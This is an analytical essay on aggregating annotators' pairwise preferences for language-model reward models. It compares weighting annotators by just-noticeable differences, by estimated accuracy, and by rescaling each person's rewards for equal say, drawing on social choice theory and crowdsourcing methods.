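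One just-noticeable difference equals 1.10 units of fitted reward for every annotator, however noisy, so dividing a raw sum by 1.10 gives the number of just-noticeable differences. The weights β_i, which nobody chose, are therefore the weights in the theorem, up to a common factor. This is an inference from comparing the two models; Argenziano and Gilboa do not discuss fitted rewards. In the earlier contest between one annotator at 95% and two at 75%, the count is 2.68 for A and 2 for B.

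Using a detection probability other than 75% would replace 1.10 with another number for every annotator without changing the ranking. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest extending their model by giving each person a family of semi-orders, one for each detection probability, with thresholds that shrink towards zero as the probability approaches 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each annotator has such a family.

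The choice of threshold matters if people's error curves differ in shape. Suppose an annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model but presses the wrong button 5% of the time. With a 75% threshold, they have 88% of the weight of an otherwise identical annotator who never slips. With a 90% threshold they have 78%, and above 95% they have none, because they never choose anything that reliably.

Anyone who accepts Edgeworth's principle does not need to know whether the earlier annotator read more carefully than the others or cared three times as much. They measure strength of preference in just-noticeable differences, and the annotator's choices do determine how many of those lie between two options. This is the view's most attractive feature, because the one quantity that analysts can estimate is then the one they want. The drawback is that an annotator who skims the answers has less at stake by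 definition, even if the subject is their own health.

The theorem supports the raw sum less firmly when the result is close. In the contest above, A is ahead by 0.68 of a just-noticeable difference. The theorem sets society's threshold at one just-noticeable difference, so a society that followed the theorem would have no preference between A and B, while the raw sum selects A.

Large counts also depend on the error model. Strictly, counting the steps between two very different answers requires a chain of intermediate answers, each just noticeably better than the one before. A Bradley–Terry fit replaces the chain with a formula. If an annotator picks A over C 99.8% of the time, the logistic curve gives 5.5 steps, but a normal distribution of errors gives only 4.2. Pairwise choices at such extreme rates provide little evidence about which curve is right.

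### The wine connoisseur

Argenziano and Gilboa raise an objection to their own rule. A connoisseur and a layperson are each to get one of two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one not. The connoisseur perceives many just-noticeable differences between the wines and the layperson hardly any, so the rule gives the better bottle to the connoisseur. Argenziano and Gilboa concede that weighting people by sensitivity in cases like this strikes most of us as "counter-intuitive if not blatantly outrageous".

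Their explanation is that we suspect the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine, and that the connoisseur may have learned only because they could afford to. They therefore add a second period to the model. A person's sensitivity to good wine starts at A_i, and in the second period it is

A_i + B_i × (1 − e^(−w))

where w is the amount of good wine that they drank in the first period and B_i is their ability to acquire the taste. The highest total over both periods can then require giving the layperson some of the good wine early on, as an investment that pays off in just-noticeable differences later. Argenziano and Gilboa mention that differences in A_i may themselves come from past consumption, which is close to the objection that Edgeworth had waved away.

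This reply is reasonable, but it depends on B_i. If the layperson can't learn, the connoisseur gets more of the good wine in both periods. Some people will find that acceptable, since good wine is wasted on someone who can't taste it. Others will still object to a rule that gives people a stronger claim the more refined their taste is.

The reply is much less useful for defending a raw sum of annotators' rewards, because that sum covers only one period. Practice at comparing model answers may well sharpen a person's judgment, but the sum gives practised annotators more weight without including what novices would notice after a year of practice, and it gives developers no reason to provide that practice.

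Another difference, which makes the annotation case worse, is that one model serves everyone, so the connoisseur's preference affects what everybody gets. In the wine example, the connoisseur gets a better bottle and the layperson still gets something to drink. If six people had to share one wine, a connoisseur who chooses dry over sweet 99% of the time would outweigh five laypeople who each choose sweet over dry 70% of the time, and all six would drink dry wine.

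### When everyone gets the same answer

The Consistency axiom concerns changes to one person's bundle, so it was never meant for such cases. Ng, who compared the two derivations in 2024, explains that this assumes no public goods or other shared circumstances vary, and nobody cares what other people have, whether out of envy or altruism or because a neighbour's smoke drifts over. He finds the axiom compelling only under these assumptions, which social choice theory has usually not made. Its founder, Kenneth Arrow, wanted the description of a social state to cover everything people might care about, including the statues a city puts up.

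Developers can't change a language model's default behaviour for one annotator and leave it the same for all the others, so the original axiom doesn't apply to it.

Ng proposes repairing the axiom by holding other people's utility levels fixed instead of their bundles. The proof then works as before, and the weights are still 1/δ_i. But he adds that choice data alone are no longer enough, and needing only choice data was the theorem's main attraction. One reason is that an annotator who notices no difference between two answers might still be slightly worse off with one of them, while the repaired axiom requires their utility to be exactly the same.

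It is also unclear whether the repaired axiom would ever apply. In the earlier example with three options, annotators 2 and 3 lose whatever annotator 1 gains, so no change affects annotator 1 alone. The same problem arises in the Moral Machine system, which has 23 features. Any 23 people with sufficiently different coefficients can all be indifferent between two outcomes only if the outcomes have identical features, and then everyone else is indifferent too. Among a million voters, therefore, no outcome can be better for one and exactly as good for all the rest. Every set of weights satisfies the axiom, so it gives no reason to prefer 1/δ_i.

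A defender can answer that the axiom also covers imaginary situations, such as the same outcome plus a private gift to one person. This restores the derivation, but only if a person's just-noticeable difference means the same for gifts as for the answers they compare. That assumption is doubtful if people are more reliable on some kinds of question than on others.

The majority axiom works better here because it applies to any two social states and doesn't involve private bundles. The derivation still moves people up and down by one unit in every combination, which a fixed list of answers won't generally allow. Ng avoids this problem by assuming that social welfare is a continuous function of people's utilities alone. For readers who accept that assumption, his argument is the better one for weighting annotators by 1/δ_i when they all get the same answer.

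Argenziano and Gilboa feel that Ng's axiom, because it counts people, comes close to assuming the addition it should deliver. They also dislike that it lets society take a cent from someone who won't notice and give it to someone who will, which seems to them a kind of deception. Ng replies that most voting methods count people, and that his axiom doesn't support taking a cent from everyone to make one person rich, because at least half of the people have to notice an improvement. He also points out that their own sum favours the transfer between two people. He is right, since a gain of more than one step and a loss of less than one step always raise the total. The complaint about unnoticed losses therefore applies to the sum itself, however it is derived.

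### Noticing a difference in a text

Even if the axioms hold and everyone agrees to count just-noticeable differences, annotators' choices may measure the wrong ones. Ng observes that a just-noticeable difference can be in an objective quantity, such as an amount of sugar, or in a person's utility. Edgeworth's principle concerns the second kind, because it is about increments of pleasure. The disabled driver notices the extra hundred metres because walking them is hard, so the difference they perceive is nearly the same as what they lose. But an annotator can notice that two texts differ without gaining or losing anything.

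Suppose a proofreader and a patient compare two explanations of how to take a medicine. One has clean punctuation and the other is slightly clearer about the dose. The proofreader chooses the clean version 99% of the time, or 4.2 just-noticeable differences. The patient chooses the clearer version 75% of the time, or one just-noticeable difference. The raw sum favours the clean version by a wide margin, although only the patient's health depends on the answer.

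The opposite error happens when something important is hard to perceive, because choices reflect what is at stake only to the extent that annotators can see it in the texts. A drug that lowers the risk of heart disease by one percentage point is valuable, but no patient can tell that it saved them. Similarly, an annotator who can't tell which of two medical answers is correct will choose at random and contribute nothing to the sum, however much following the wrong one would harm them.

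The view is therefore most convincing when annotators compare things they will use themselves and whose effects they feel directly, as the blind annotator does with the garbled table, and least convincing when they judge on other people's behalf. Visitors to Moral Machine were in no danger from the car with the failed brakes. A visitor who spared the passengers every time may have had a firm principle or a quick way of getting through the questions, but had no more at stake than one who hesitated.

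## View two: consistent people count for more because they are better evidence

On this view, annotators are measuring instruments, and a consistent annotator deserves more weight for the same reason that a precise scale does, regardless of how much anyone cares about the outcome. For example, if one of two explanations of a medicine gives the wrong dose, there is a fact about which is better, and a pharmacist with nothing at stake will still spot the error more reliably than most patients.

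### The best weight for a fallible voter

Condorcet showed in 1785 that if independent voters are equally accurate and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush dropped the assumption of equal accuracy in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). They considered people who share the same objectives but differ in their ability to find the right course of action, such as three department heads who run a firm together.

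The best rule for such a group follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the better option, that voter i picks the better one with probability p_i, and that voters make their errors independently. A vote for A from voter i is then p_i / (1 − p_i) times as likely if A is better as it is if B is better. Each vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by that number, and each vote for B divides them by it. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote in which voter i has weight

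ln(p_i / (1 − p_i))

*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) works through a group of five in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. The group is right 90% of the time if one of the two best members decides alone, and 87.7% of the time if it takes a simple majority vote. Log-odds weighting gives the two best members a weight of 2.20 each and the others 0.41 each, so the two best members decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. The group is then right 92.7% of the time.

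A voter's weight depends only on that voter's accuracy, so it stays the same whoever else is in the group. Shapley and Grofman found this counterintuitive, and they note that these are the only weights, up to a common scaling factor, that are optimal in every group. This independence also makes the rule seem well suited to separate fits, which compute each annotator's rewards without using anyone else's answers.

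### The same number as a fitted reward

An annotator who picks A at rate p has a fitted reward difference of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is exactly the best weight for a voter with accuracy p. The raw sum is therefore the best possible rule if consistency equals accuracy, meaning that an option an annotator picks 95% of the time has a 95% chance of being the better one. In the earlier contest between one annotator at 95% and two at 75%, the odds in favour of A would then be 19 to 9, so A would have a 68% chance of being the better option.

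That could happen if annotators held well-calibrated beliefs and answered in proportion to them, which psychologists call probability matching. But an annotator who wants to be right as often as possible will pick A every time, even if they are only 60% sure of it, and so will be perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

The condition looks even shakier when annotators answer the same question many times, because people make two kinds of error. Some errors are independent slips. If an annotator is right 75% of the time and slips independently each time, the option they pick more often in 25 answers has a probability above 99% of being right. Their answers together are then excellent evidence, but their fitted difference stays near 1.10. Other errors, such as mistaking length for quality, persist however many times the question is repeated. With many answers from each person, these persistent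 errors are the ones that matter, and consistency doesn't measure them.

Consider an annotator who picks the longer of two answers 99% of the time.

| How often the longer answer is better | Annotator's accuracy | Best weight | Weight in the raw sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 98% | 3.90 | 4.60 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 4.60 |
| 10% | 11% | −2.11 | 4.60 |

The best weight in the last row is negative because the choices of a person who is usually wrong are evidence for the opposite answer. A raw sum never gives anyone a negative weight, since each person's fitted rewards agree with their own choices.

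The log-odds rule also requires independent errors. Suppose ten annotators from one agency were trained into the same habit, and each picks the longer answer 90% of the time. Multiplying their odds gives about 3.5 billion to one in favour of the longer answer. If they all share one error, the right figure is 9 to 1, because the other nine annotators add no new evidence. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating people with correlated judgments as a bloc, with a single log-odds weight based on the bloc's overall accuracy. They also construct cases where no weighted vote is the best rule. In one of them, exactly one of three voters is sure to be wrong, so a unanimous vote must be mistaken and the group does best to reverse it. That case is contrived, but annotators who work from the same guidelines often share habits.

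### Grading annotators without an answer key

Accuracy is hard to measure without an answer key. In *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) report a way to grade true–false exams without one, by counting how often each person agrees with the majority.

It works because an annotator agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong. If annotator i is right with probability p_i, and a majority of the others is right with probability P, independently of i, then

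rate of agreement − 1/2 = (2P − 1) × (p_i − 1/2)

Suppose the majority is right 90% of the time. An annotator who is right 80% of the time will agree with it in 74% of cases, so an analyst who observes 74% agreement can infer 80% accuracy. Higher agreement means higher accuracy as long as the majority is right more than half the time. If the majority is usually wrong, the method gives the least accurate annotators the highest accuracy estimates.

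Most crowdsourcing methods rely on some version of this idea. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) describes two popular ones. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates how likely each annotator is to give each label when another is correct, alternating between guessing the true labels and updating those estimates. GLAD, from 2009, gives each annotator an ability and each example a difficulty, and puts their product into the logistic function. The paper's own method combines annotators' labels with a classifier's predictions, and weights each annotator by how far their agreement with other annotators exceeds what always guessing the most common label would achieve. If that guess is right 60% of the time, an annotator with 90% agreement gets a weight of 0.75 and one with 70% agreement gets 0.25.

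For pairwise comparisons, the closest relative of the separate fit is the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry–Luce model:

chance that i chooses a over b = σ(γ_i × (s(a) − s(b)))

Here s(a) is a score for option a that all annotators share (unrelated to the width s of an error distribution), and γ_i is annotator i's reliability. The formula is the same as for separate fits, except that γ_i replaces β_i and the shared score replaces each person's own utility. A fitting procedure starts with equal reliabilities, then alternates between adjusting the scores and adjusting the reliabilities. Each of annotator i's answers influences the scores in proportion to γ_i, and γ_i rises when annotator i agrees with the current scores more often than the model predicts.

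CrowdBT, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (2013), handles reliability differently. It assumes that annotator i answers according to the common scores with probability η_i and according to the reversed scores otherwise:

chance that i chooses a over b = η_i × σ(s(a) − s(b)) + (1 − η_i) × σ(s(b) − s(a))

An η_i of 1/2 describes someone who guesses, and an η_i near 0 describes someone who reliably picks the wrong option. CrowdBT can therefore treat the second person's vote for a as evidence for b, in line with the log-odds rule. The heterogeneous model keeps γ_i above zero, so it can at most ignore that person's votes.

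If everyone shares one set of scores, then with enough data each person's fitted rewards are γ_i × s(a) plus a constant, and adding them up with any positive weights ranks the options correctly. Weighting helps because data are limited. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* proves that when reliabilities differ, estimating them gives more precise common scores in large samples than assuming everyone is equally reliable.

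The same paper compares seven ways of ranking 490 documents by reading difficulty, using 12,728 comparisons from 624 annotators. It checks the rankings against the documents' known reading levels with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Three versions of the heterogeneous model, which assume different error distributions, scored between 0.368 and 0.375. CrowdBT scored 0.354 and the plain Bradley–Terry model 0.340. The best method therefore put about 69% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the plain model.

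This gain is modest even though the task suits the view well, since documents do have reading levels. Adding a reliability parameter to another standard model, Thurstone's Case V, raised τ only from 0.338 to 0.339, and the plain Bradley–Terry scores had a smaller squared error than any method with reliabilities. Only about twenty comparisons were available per annotator, which is little data for estimating reliability. The paper also describes the test as semi-synthetic, with simulated annotators, so it is weaker evidence about how real people err. Shapley and Grofman had expected small gains in large groups, where a simple majority may already be close to optimal.

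### Agreeing with others and agreeing with oneself

The crowdsourcing models and the raw sum both give more weight to "reliable" people, but they measure reliability differently. A model with common scores measures how well an annotator agrees with everyone else, while a separate fit for each annotator measures how consistent that person's own judgments are. Someone who firmly holds a minority view would therefore count as unreliable by the first measure and reliable by the second.

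Suppose seven annotators pick B over A 90% of the time, and three pick A over B 99.5% of the time. In the raw sum, the three contribute 3 × 5.29 = 15.9 for A and the seven contribute 7 × 2.20 = 15.4 for B, so A wins. The heterogeneous model has only one score difference between A and B, with the same sign for everyone. If B has the higher score, the model can match the seven perfectly, but its best fit for the other three sets γ_i close to zero, which treats their answers as coin flips. If A has the higher score, the model can match the three but treats the seven's answers as coin flips. The recorded answers are more probable when B has the higher score, so B wins and the three most consistent annotators get almost no weight.

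However, common scores don't always protect a majority. When one annotator picks A 95% of the time and two pick B 75% of the time, the same comparison of likelihoods favours A, because the two look more like coin flippers than the one does. Analysts therefore need a fairly large group, or many different comparisons, before they can learn much about anyone from their agreement with others.

The right measure depends on why the three prefer A. If they have all misread the instructions, their consistency is not evidence that A is better, and the common-score model should ignore them. But if A is in plain language and they are the only annotators who struggle with long sentences, the model ignores the most informative annotators. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate* avoids this problem by limiting its scope. It uses examples such as judging how hard a courier's delivery route is, where it attributes disagreement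 to differences in expertise, and it leaves polarized experts to future work.

Language-model developers have begun to use reliability weights on much less factual questions. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that standard training treats a 3-to-2 vote between two responses the same as a 5-to-0 vote. They fit the votes with a Dawid–Skene model, which assumes that every comparison has a latent true preference, and define each annotator's reliability as the average rate at which they match it. They then give more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree, and report better results than standard methods.

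They add that the latent preference is a statistical summary of conflicting labels and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer. But the method still scores people against it. If seven annotators always prefer concise answers and three always prefer detailed ones, a fit that starts from the majority's answers will give the three a reliability near zero. Their votes then count for almost nothing in the measure of agreement, and training treats a steady 7-to-3 split as nearly unanimous. In a raw sum, by contrast, the three would keep their full weight and could increase it by being firmer.

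Accuracy can be defined even for questions of taste. Shapley and Grofman suggest defining the correct choice as the one that a majority of an infinitely large electorate would make. Log-odds weights then give the best estimate of what most people want, which is a sensible goal for a pollster with a small sample. But under this definition, people are "wrong" whenever they disagree with the majority. Someone who does so on most questions should therefore get a negative weight, which few people would accept as a way of taking their wishes into account.

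### Answers with no preference behind them

Another argument for weighting by consistency is that an unstable answer may express no preference at all, and if so, ignoring it is unfair to nobody. This argument applies even when a question has no right answer. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes it from survey research. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people, when asked the same political question again later, gave answers barely related to their first ones. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because people give them to be cooperative, without having an opinion.

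Ghafouri and colleagues found similar cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One annotator saw the greeting "Hello" with the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Of 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes. They judged this by asking themselves whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the exchange, so the share depends a good deal on what preferences they could imagine.

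They propose measuring each annotator's reliability directly. An annotator would see some items again later, in different words or in a different order, and would answer several questions about the same value. The analyst would combine the four resulting measures of consistency into a single score, perhaps by averaging them or by taking the lowest, and multiply the annotator's contribution to the training loss by it:

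total loss = sum over annotators of (reliability × that annotator's loss)

Weighting each annotator's loss by their reliability changes a pooled fit, where one set of rewards is fitted to everyone's choices. It would do nothing in a separate fit without a regularizer, because multiplying a person's whole loss by a constant doesn't change which rewards minimize it. To get the same effect in a raw sum, an analyst would have to multiply the fitted rewards by reliability, which counts consistency twice. An annotator who picks A 95% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions 90.5% of the time, and one who picks B 75% of the time does so 62.5% of the time. If the fitted rewards are multiplied by these rates, the lone A annotator's lead over the two B annotators grows from 0.75 to 1.29.

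The raw sum already gives pure non-attitudes almost no weight, except when records are short. Someone answering by coin flip will give the same answer five times in a row one time in sixteen.

Weighting by reliability can also change the group's apparent preference. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They see this as a sign that unstable answers bias the aggregate towards permissiveness. But part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering or weighting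 produces a better reward model.

They are careful about how much consistency proves. They accept that an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts can have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They also point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every repetition test while judging something other than what the developer asked about, like the annotator who always picks the longer answer.

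The strongest objection to reliability weighting is that people don't lose their claim to consideration by being unsure. A patient may waver between two explanations of a treatment because the choice is hard and matters a great deal to them. In an election, a voter who decided at the last minute gets one vote, the same as anyone else.

A defender of the evidence view can reply that giving someone's answers little weight needn't mean giving their interests little weight. If the aim is to find the explanation that serves every patient best, the unsure patient benefits when the developer relies on people who can tell which explanation is correct. This is a good reply when the explanations differ in the dose, but when they differ in bluntness, the pharmacist's consistent preference for the blunter one is poor evidence of what the unsure patient would be glad to have read.

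## View three: give each annotator an equal say by rescaling

Giving consistent annotators extra weight is justified only if they judge better, as a pharmacist might compared with a patient, or have more at stake, as the person with the illness might. An analyst can't tell whether either is true from the fitted rewards alone. If they don't know why one annotator's rewards are more spread out than another's, they can remove the difference by dividing each annotator's rewards by a measure of that annotator's spread before adding them up.

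One argument for rescaling is that nobody chose the weights in the raw sum. They depend on how carefully people read, how often each person answered and which regularizer the analyst used. A developer who had to publish each annotator's weight would find it hard to justify the small weights to the people who had them.

Equal weights are easier to justify when nobody has a defensible unit for comparing different people's gains. Edgeworth believed people differ in their capacity for pleasure and that the difference should count. The economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity rests on an ethical principle, not scientific proof. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, follow Robbins and treat people as if they had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't.

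### Two ways to rescale

The simplest method divides by the range:

r_i(a) / (highest r_i − lowest r_i)

The other common method measures each reward in standard deviations from the annotator's own average:

(r_i(a) − mean of r_i) / (standard deviation of r_i)

A fitted reward is β_i × u_i(a) plus a constant, so β_i multiplies the top and bottom of both fractions and cancels. An annotator's noise then doesn't affect their weight, at least when the fit is exact.

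In the example with three annotators and three options, annotator 1's fitted rewards have a range of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.51. For each of the other two annotators, the range is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.84.

| Option | Raw sum | Sum after dividing by range | Sum in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 1 | −1.35 |
| B | 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.32 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 1.03 |

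Both methods choose C, the favourite of two of the three annotators, while the raw sum chooses A.

With only two options, either method amounts to a majority vote, because the range then equals the difference between the two rewards. The annotator who picks A over B 95% of the time loses two votes to one to the pair who each pick B 75% of the time. Someone who picks A 51% of the time would have as much influence as someone who picks it 99% of the time.

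### Relative utilitarianism

Economists call the sum of range-rescaled utilities relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived it in *Relative Utilitarianism* for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from choices between gambles. For example, if a person likes A most and C least, and is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

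They started from Kenneth Arrow's proof that no reasonable voting rule satisfies a short list of conditions. One of these, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, shows why one might want to drop it. In his example, two people have different favourites, and each gives their own favourite a utility of 1 and the other's a utility of 0. A third option is a compromise with utility α for both. Arrow's condition forces the group to rank the compromise in the same place for every α between 0 and 1, but it seems reasonable to rank it last when α is 0.01 and first when α is 0.99. Relative utilitarianism adds the two people's utilities, so each favourite totals 1, the compromise totals 2α, and the compromise wins when α is above one half.

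Dhillon and Mertens therefore removed the part of Arrow's condition that makes the group ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. The remaining part concerns redundant options, meaning those that every person considers exactly as good as some gamble over the other options. If people change their minds only about redundant options, the group's ranking of the others must stay the same. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies both this requirement and weakened versions of Arrow's other conditions.

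A later derivation by Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, shows more clearly what each condition does. They assume a planner whose choices follow a weighted sum of 0-to-1 utilities, with weights that may depend on everyone's preferences. They ask how much the planner would reduce one person's chance of getting their favourite option to slightly raise another person's chance of getting theirs.

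Their separability axiom makes this exchange rate depend only on the two people's own preferences, so the planner can't give someone extra weight for having unusual tastes. The invariance axiom says that changes in views about redundant options don't affect the rate. If there are enough options, a person's weight then can't depend on their preferences at all, which rules out giving people less weight for having bad taste. Anonymity then makes all the weights equal. The planner has no information about error rates, so consistency can't affect the weights. Börgers and Choo present the axioms as a description of how a planner might behave and take no position on how a planner should.

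Karni and Weymark argue that everyone's utility should get equal weight once it is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group ranks gambles by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose that a change from one gamble to another raises annotator j's rescaled utility by 0.1, lowers annotator k's by 0.1 and leaves everyone else indifferent. Karni and Weymark's impartiality axiom requires the group to be indifferent too, because the two people's preferences are equally strong. Therefore w_j × 0.1 = w_k × 0.1, and the two weights are equal.

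The result depends mostly on the axiom, which counts two preferences as equally strong when they cover the same fraction of each person's range. A critic of rescaling would deny this. Karni and Weymark call the axiom a normative judgment and don't claim that their result is a compelling argument for using the rule. The proof also needs each person to have a pair of gambles that only they care about. Annotators 2 and 3 in the main example have identical preferences, so neither has such a pair, and there are far too many Moral Machine voters for each to have one.

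Applying these theorems to fitted rewards requires another assumption. Annotator 1's reward for B lies 30% of the way from C to A because of how often they choose B over C and A over B. Labelling tasks don't test whether they would swap B for a gamble with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C. The theorems support dividing fitted rewards by their range only if the annotator's choices about such gambles would also place B 30% of the way from C to A.

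### Variance normalization

In 1970 Amartya Sen pointed out that scales other than 0-to-1 also look fair. For example, an analyst could set each person's worst option to 0 and make their utilities add up to 1. In the main example, Sen's alternative gives A 0.77, B 1.05 and C 1.18, so C still wins. But annotator 1 gets 31% more weight than annotator 2, even though their preferences are exact mirror images.

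Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reject Sen's alternative because of this kind of asymmetry. They focus mainly on people who are unsure which moral theory is correct and want to weigh each theory's verdict by how much they believe it, but they argue that the same methods apply to comparisons between people. Their aim is "equal say", which they define precisely in two ways.

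One way to measure an annotator's influence is to treat their rewards for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. If all the coordinates are equal, the annotator is indifferent and doesn't affect how the sum ranks the options. Influence can therefore be measured as the distance from the nearest point of indifference. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal standard deviations. If distance instead means the largest difference in any single coordinate, equal influence means equal ranges. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find straight-line distance the most natural choice but admit that it isn't obviously correct here.

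In their other argument, one annotator gets a tiny amount of extra weight when nobody knows what the rest of the group wants. The chance that this tips the decision from B to A is proportional to the gap between the annotator's rewards for A and B. If it does, the annotator gains that gap. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap over all pairs of options is proportional to the variance of the annotator's rewards. By this measure, annotators have an equal say when their rewards have equal variance. (An analyst who counts only the chance of tipping the decision should equalize the average gap instead.) The three philosophers tentatively prefer variance because both arguments, in their most natural form, lead to it.

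Range and standard deviation can choose different winners. Suppose two annotators compare ten answers, five with tables and five without. A blind annotator gives every answer without a table a reward of 1 and every answer with one 0. A sighted annotator gives 1 to a clear favourite that contains a table, 0.2 to one of the answers without a table, and 0 to the rest. Both ranges are 1, so dividing by range changes nothing, and the mildly liked answer wins by 1.2 to 1. The standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.30. Dividing by them gives the mildly liked answer 2.67 and the sighted annotator's favourite 3.34, so the favourite wins. (Subtracting the means would lower all ten totals equally.)

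For the blind annotator, 25 of the 45 possible pairs have a full-sized gap, compared with 8 for the sighted annotator. Dividing by range therefore gives the blind annotator more influence over a typical choice. Dividing by standard deviation corrects for this.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think the correction is necessary because of cases like Sophie's. She gives 1% credence to a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Giving both theories the same range makes a lie count as badly under the first as ten billion lives of agony under the second. Sophie would then have to tell a murderer at the door the truth about her family.

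That is a strong objection to dividing by range when a theory has only two categories of action, but it is less convincing for the blind annotator, who sorts answers into two categories because half of them are unreadable.

### What happens to the stakes

Dividing by a person's spread ignores any reason the spread might be wide. In the main example, if annotator 1 has the illness that the answers are about and cares three times as much as the others, C is the worst option for the group, but rescaling still chooses it.

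Several philosophers and economists have objected to the 0-to-1 scale, or zero–one rule, for this reason. James Griffin called the assumption that everyone reaches the same peaks and valleys "just false". Sen wanted to allow for people with a lower capacity for satisfaction. Peter Hammond complained that stretching an undemanding person's scale to match that of a greedy person rewards the greedy one.

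Grilo (2026), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, posted a language model's summary of a 1995 article by Daniel Hausman, who said he thought the summary was accurate. Hausman argues, with no need to appeal to fairness, that the zero–one rule is the only correct method if, as many economists suppose, being well off just means having one's preferences satisfied. Two people who each have everything they want must then be equally well off, because neither has any preference left to satisfy, and two people at the bottom of their rankings must be equally badly off. Hausman agrees with the critics that the rule's results are implausible, but he concludes that well-being must be something other than the satisfaction of preferences.

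This reply is little help to someone who wants to rescale annotators' rewards. Hausman's scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, and he distinguishes it from one that runs from the best to the worst of the options on offer. If an annotator's least favourite of ten answers is slightly dull, that answer is nowhere near the bottom of Hausman's scale.

A better defence is that equal say is a rule for making decisions and doesn't need to describe how much people care. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mention the utility monster, a person whose preferences are so strong that they would decide everything. One can accept that the monster really cares more and still think it unfair for one person to have that much control. Equal votes in elections have the same justification, since nobody believes that all voters have the same amount at stake.

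Rescaling can also preserve some information about stakes if the analyst applies it to many prompts at once. Suppose two annotators disagree about two prompts, one on health and one on poetry. Annotator 1's fitted differences are 4 on health and 1 on poetry, and annotator 2's are 1 on each.

| | Health | Poetry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescaled on each prompt, annotator 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rescaled on each prompt, annotator 2 | 1 | 1 |
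| Rescaled by average range, annotator 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Rescaled by average range, annotator 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the analyst rescales on each prompt separately, both disagreements end in ties. If the analyst divides by each person's average range over the two prompts, annotator 1's preference wins on health and annotator 2's wins on poetry. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call these methods narrow and broad normalization, and they prefer the broad kind mainly, among other reasons, because it lets some decisions matter more than others. In effect, it gives everyone the same total influence, with more of it on the prompts where their own rewards differ most.

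Broad rescaling still doesn't account for one person having more at stake overall. It also assumes that an annotator is equally noisy on every topic. If annotator 1's difference on health is large because they are a nurse who can easily tell those answers apart, their larger share of influence there reflects skill as much as concern.

### The choice of options

Rescaling makes an annotator's weight depend on which answers are in the set. In the main example, C wins after each annotator's rewards are divided by their range. Suppose the set also includes an answer D, which annotators 2 and 3 find offensive, with a fitted reward of −3, and which annotator 1 considers exactly as bad as C.

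| Option | Annotator 1 | Annotators 2 and 3, each | Sum after dividing by range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 0 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.06 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Adding D changes the winner from C to A, even though nobody ranks D above any other option. It widens the range of annotators 2 and 3 from 2 to 5, so after rescaling, each one's preference for C over A counts for only 0.4. Their combined 0.8 is less than the 1 that annotator 1 contributes in favor of A. Dividing by standard deviation also makes A the winner, with totals of 1.55 for A, 1.29 for B and 1.17 for C. The raw sums for these three options stay the same because their fitted rewards don't change.

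This matters in practice because developers choose which answers to include. If they include one that a group strongly dislikes, they reduce that group's influence over all the other answers, whether they mean to or not.

Karni and Weymark call such reversals arguably unsatisfactory. Dhillon and Mertens see the dependence as unavoidable, since the only evidence that someone strongly prefers x to y is how they compare x and y with other options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post about joint work with the same three philosophers, reports that no method of this kind can be independent of irrelevant options unless it lets one person decide everything or makes choices that everyone agrees are worse. The raw sum avoids this limitation because it takes its unit from each person's noise, which bare utilities don't contain.

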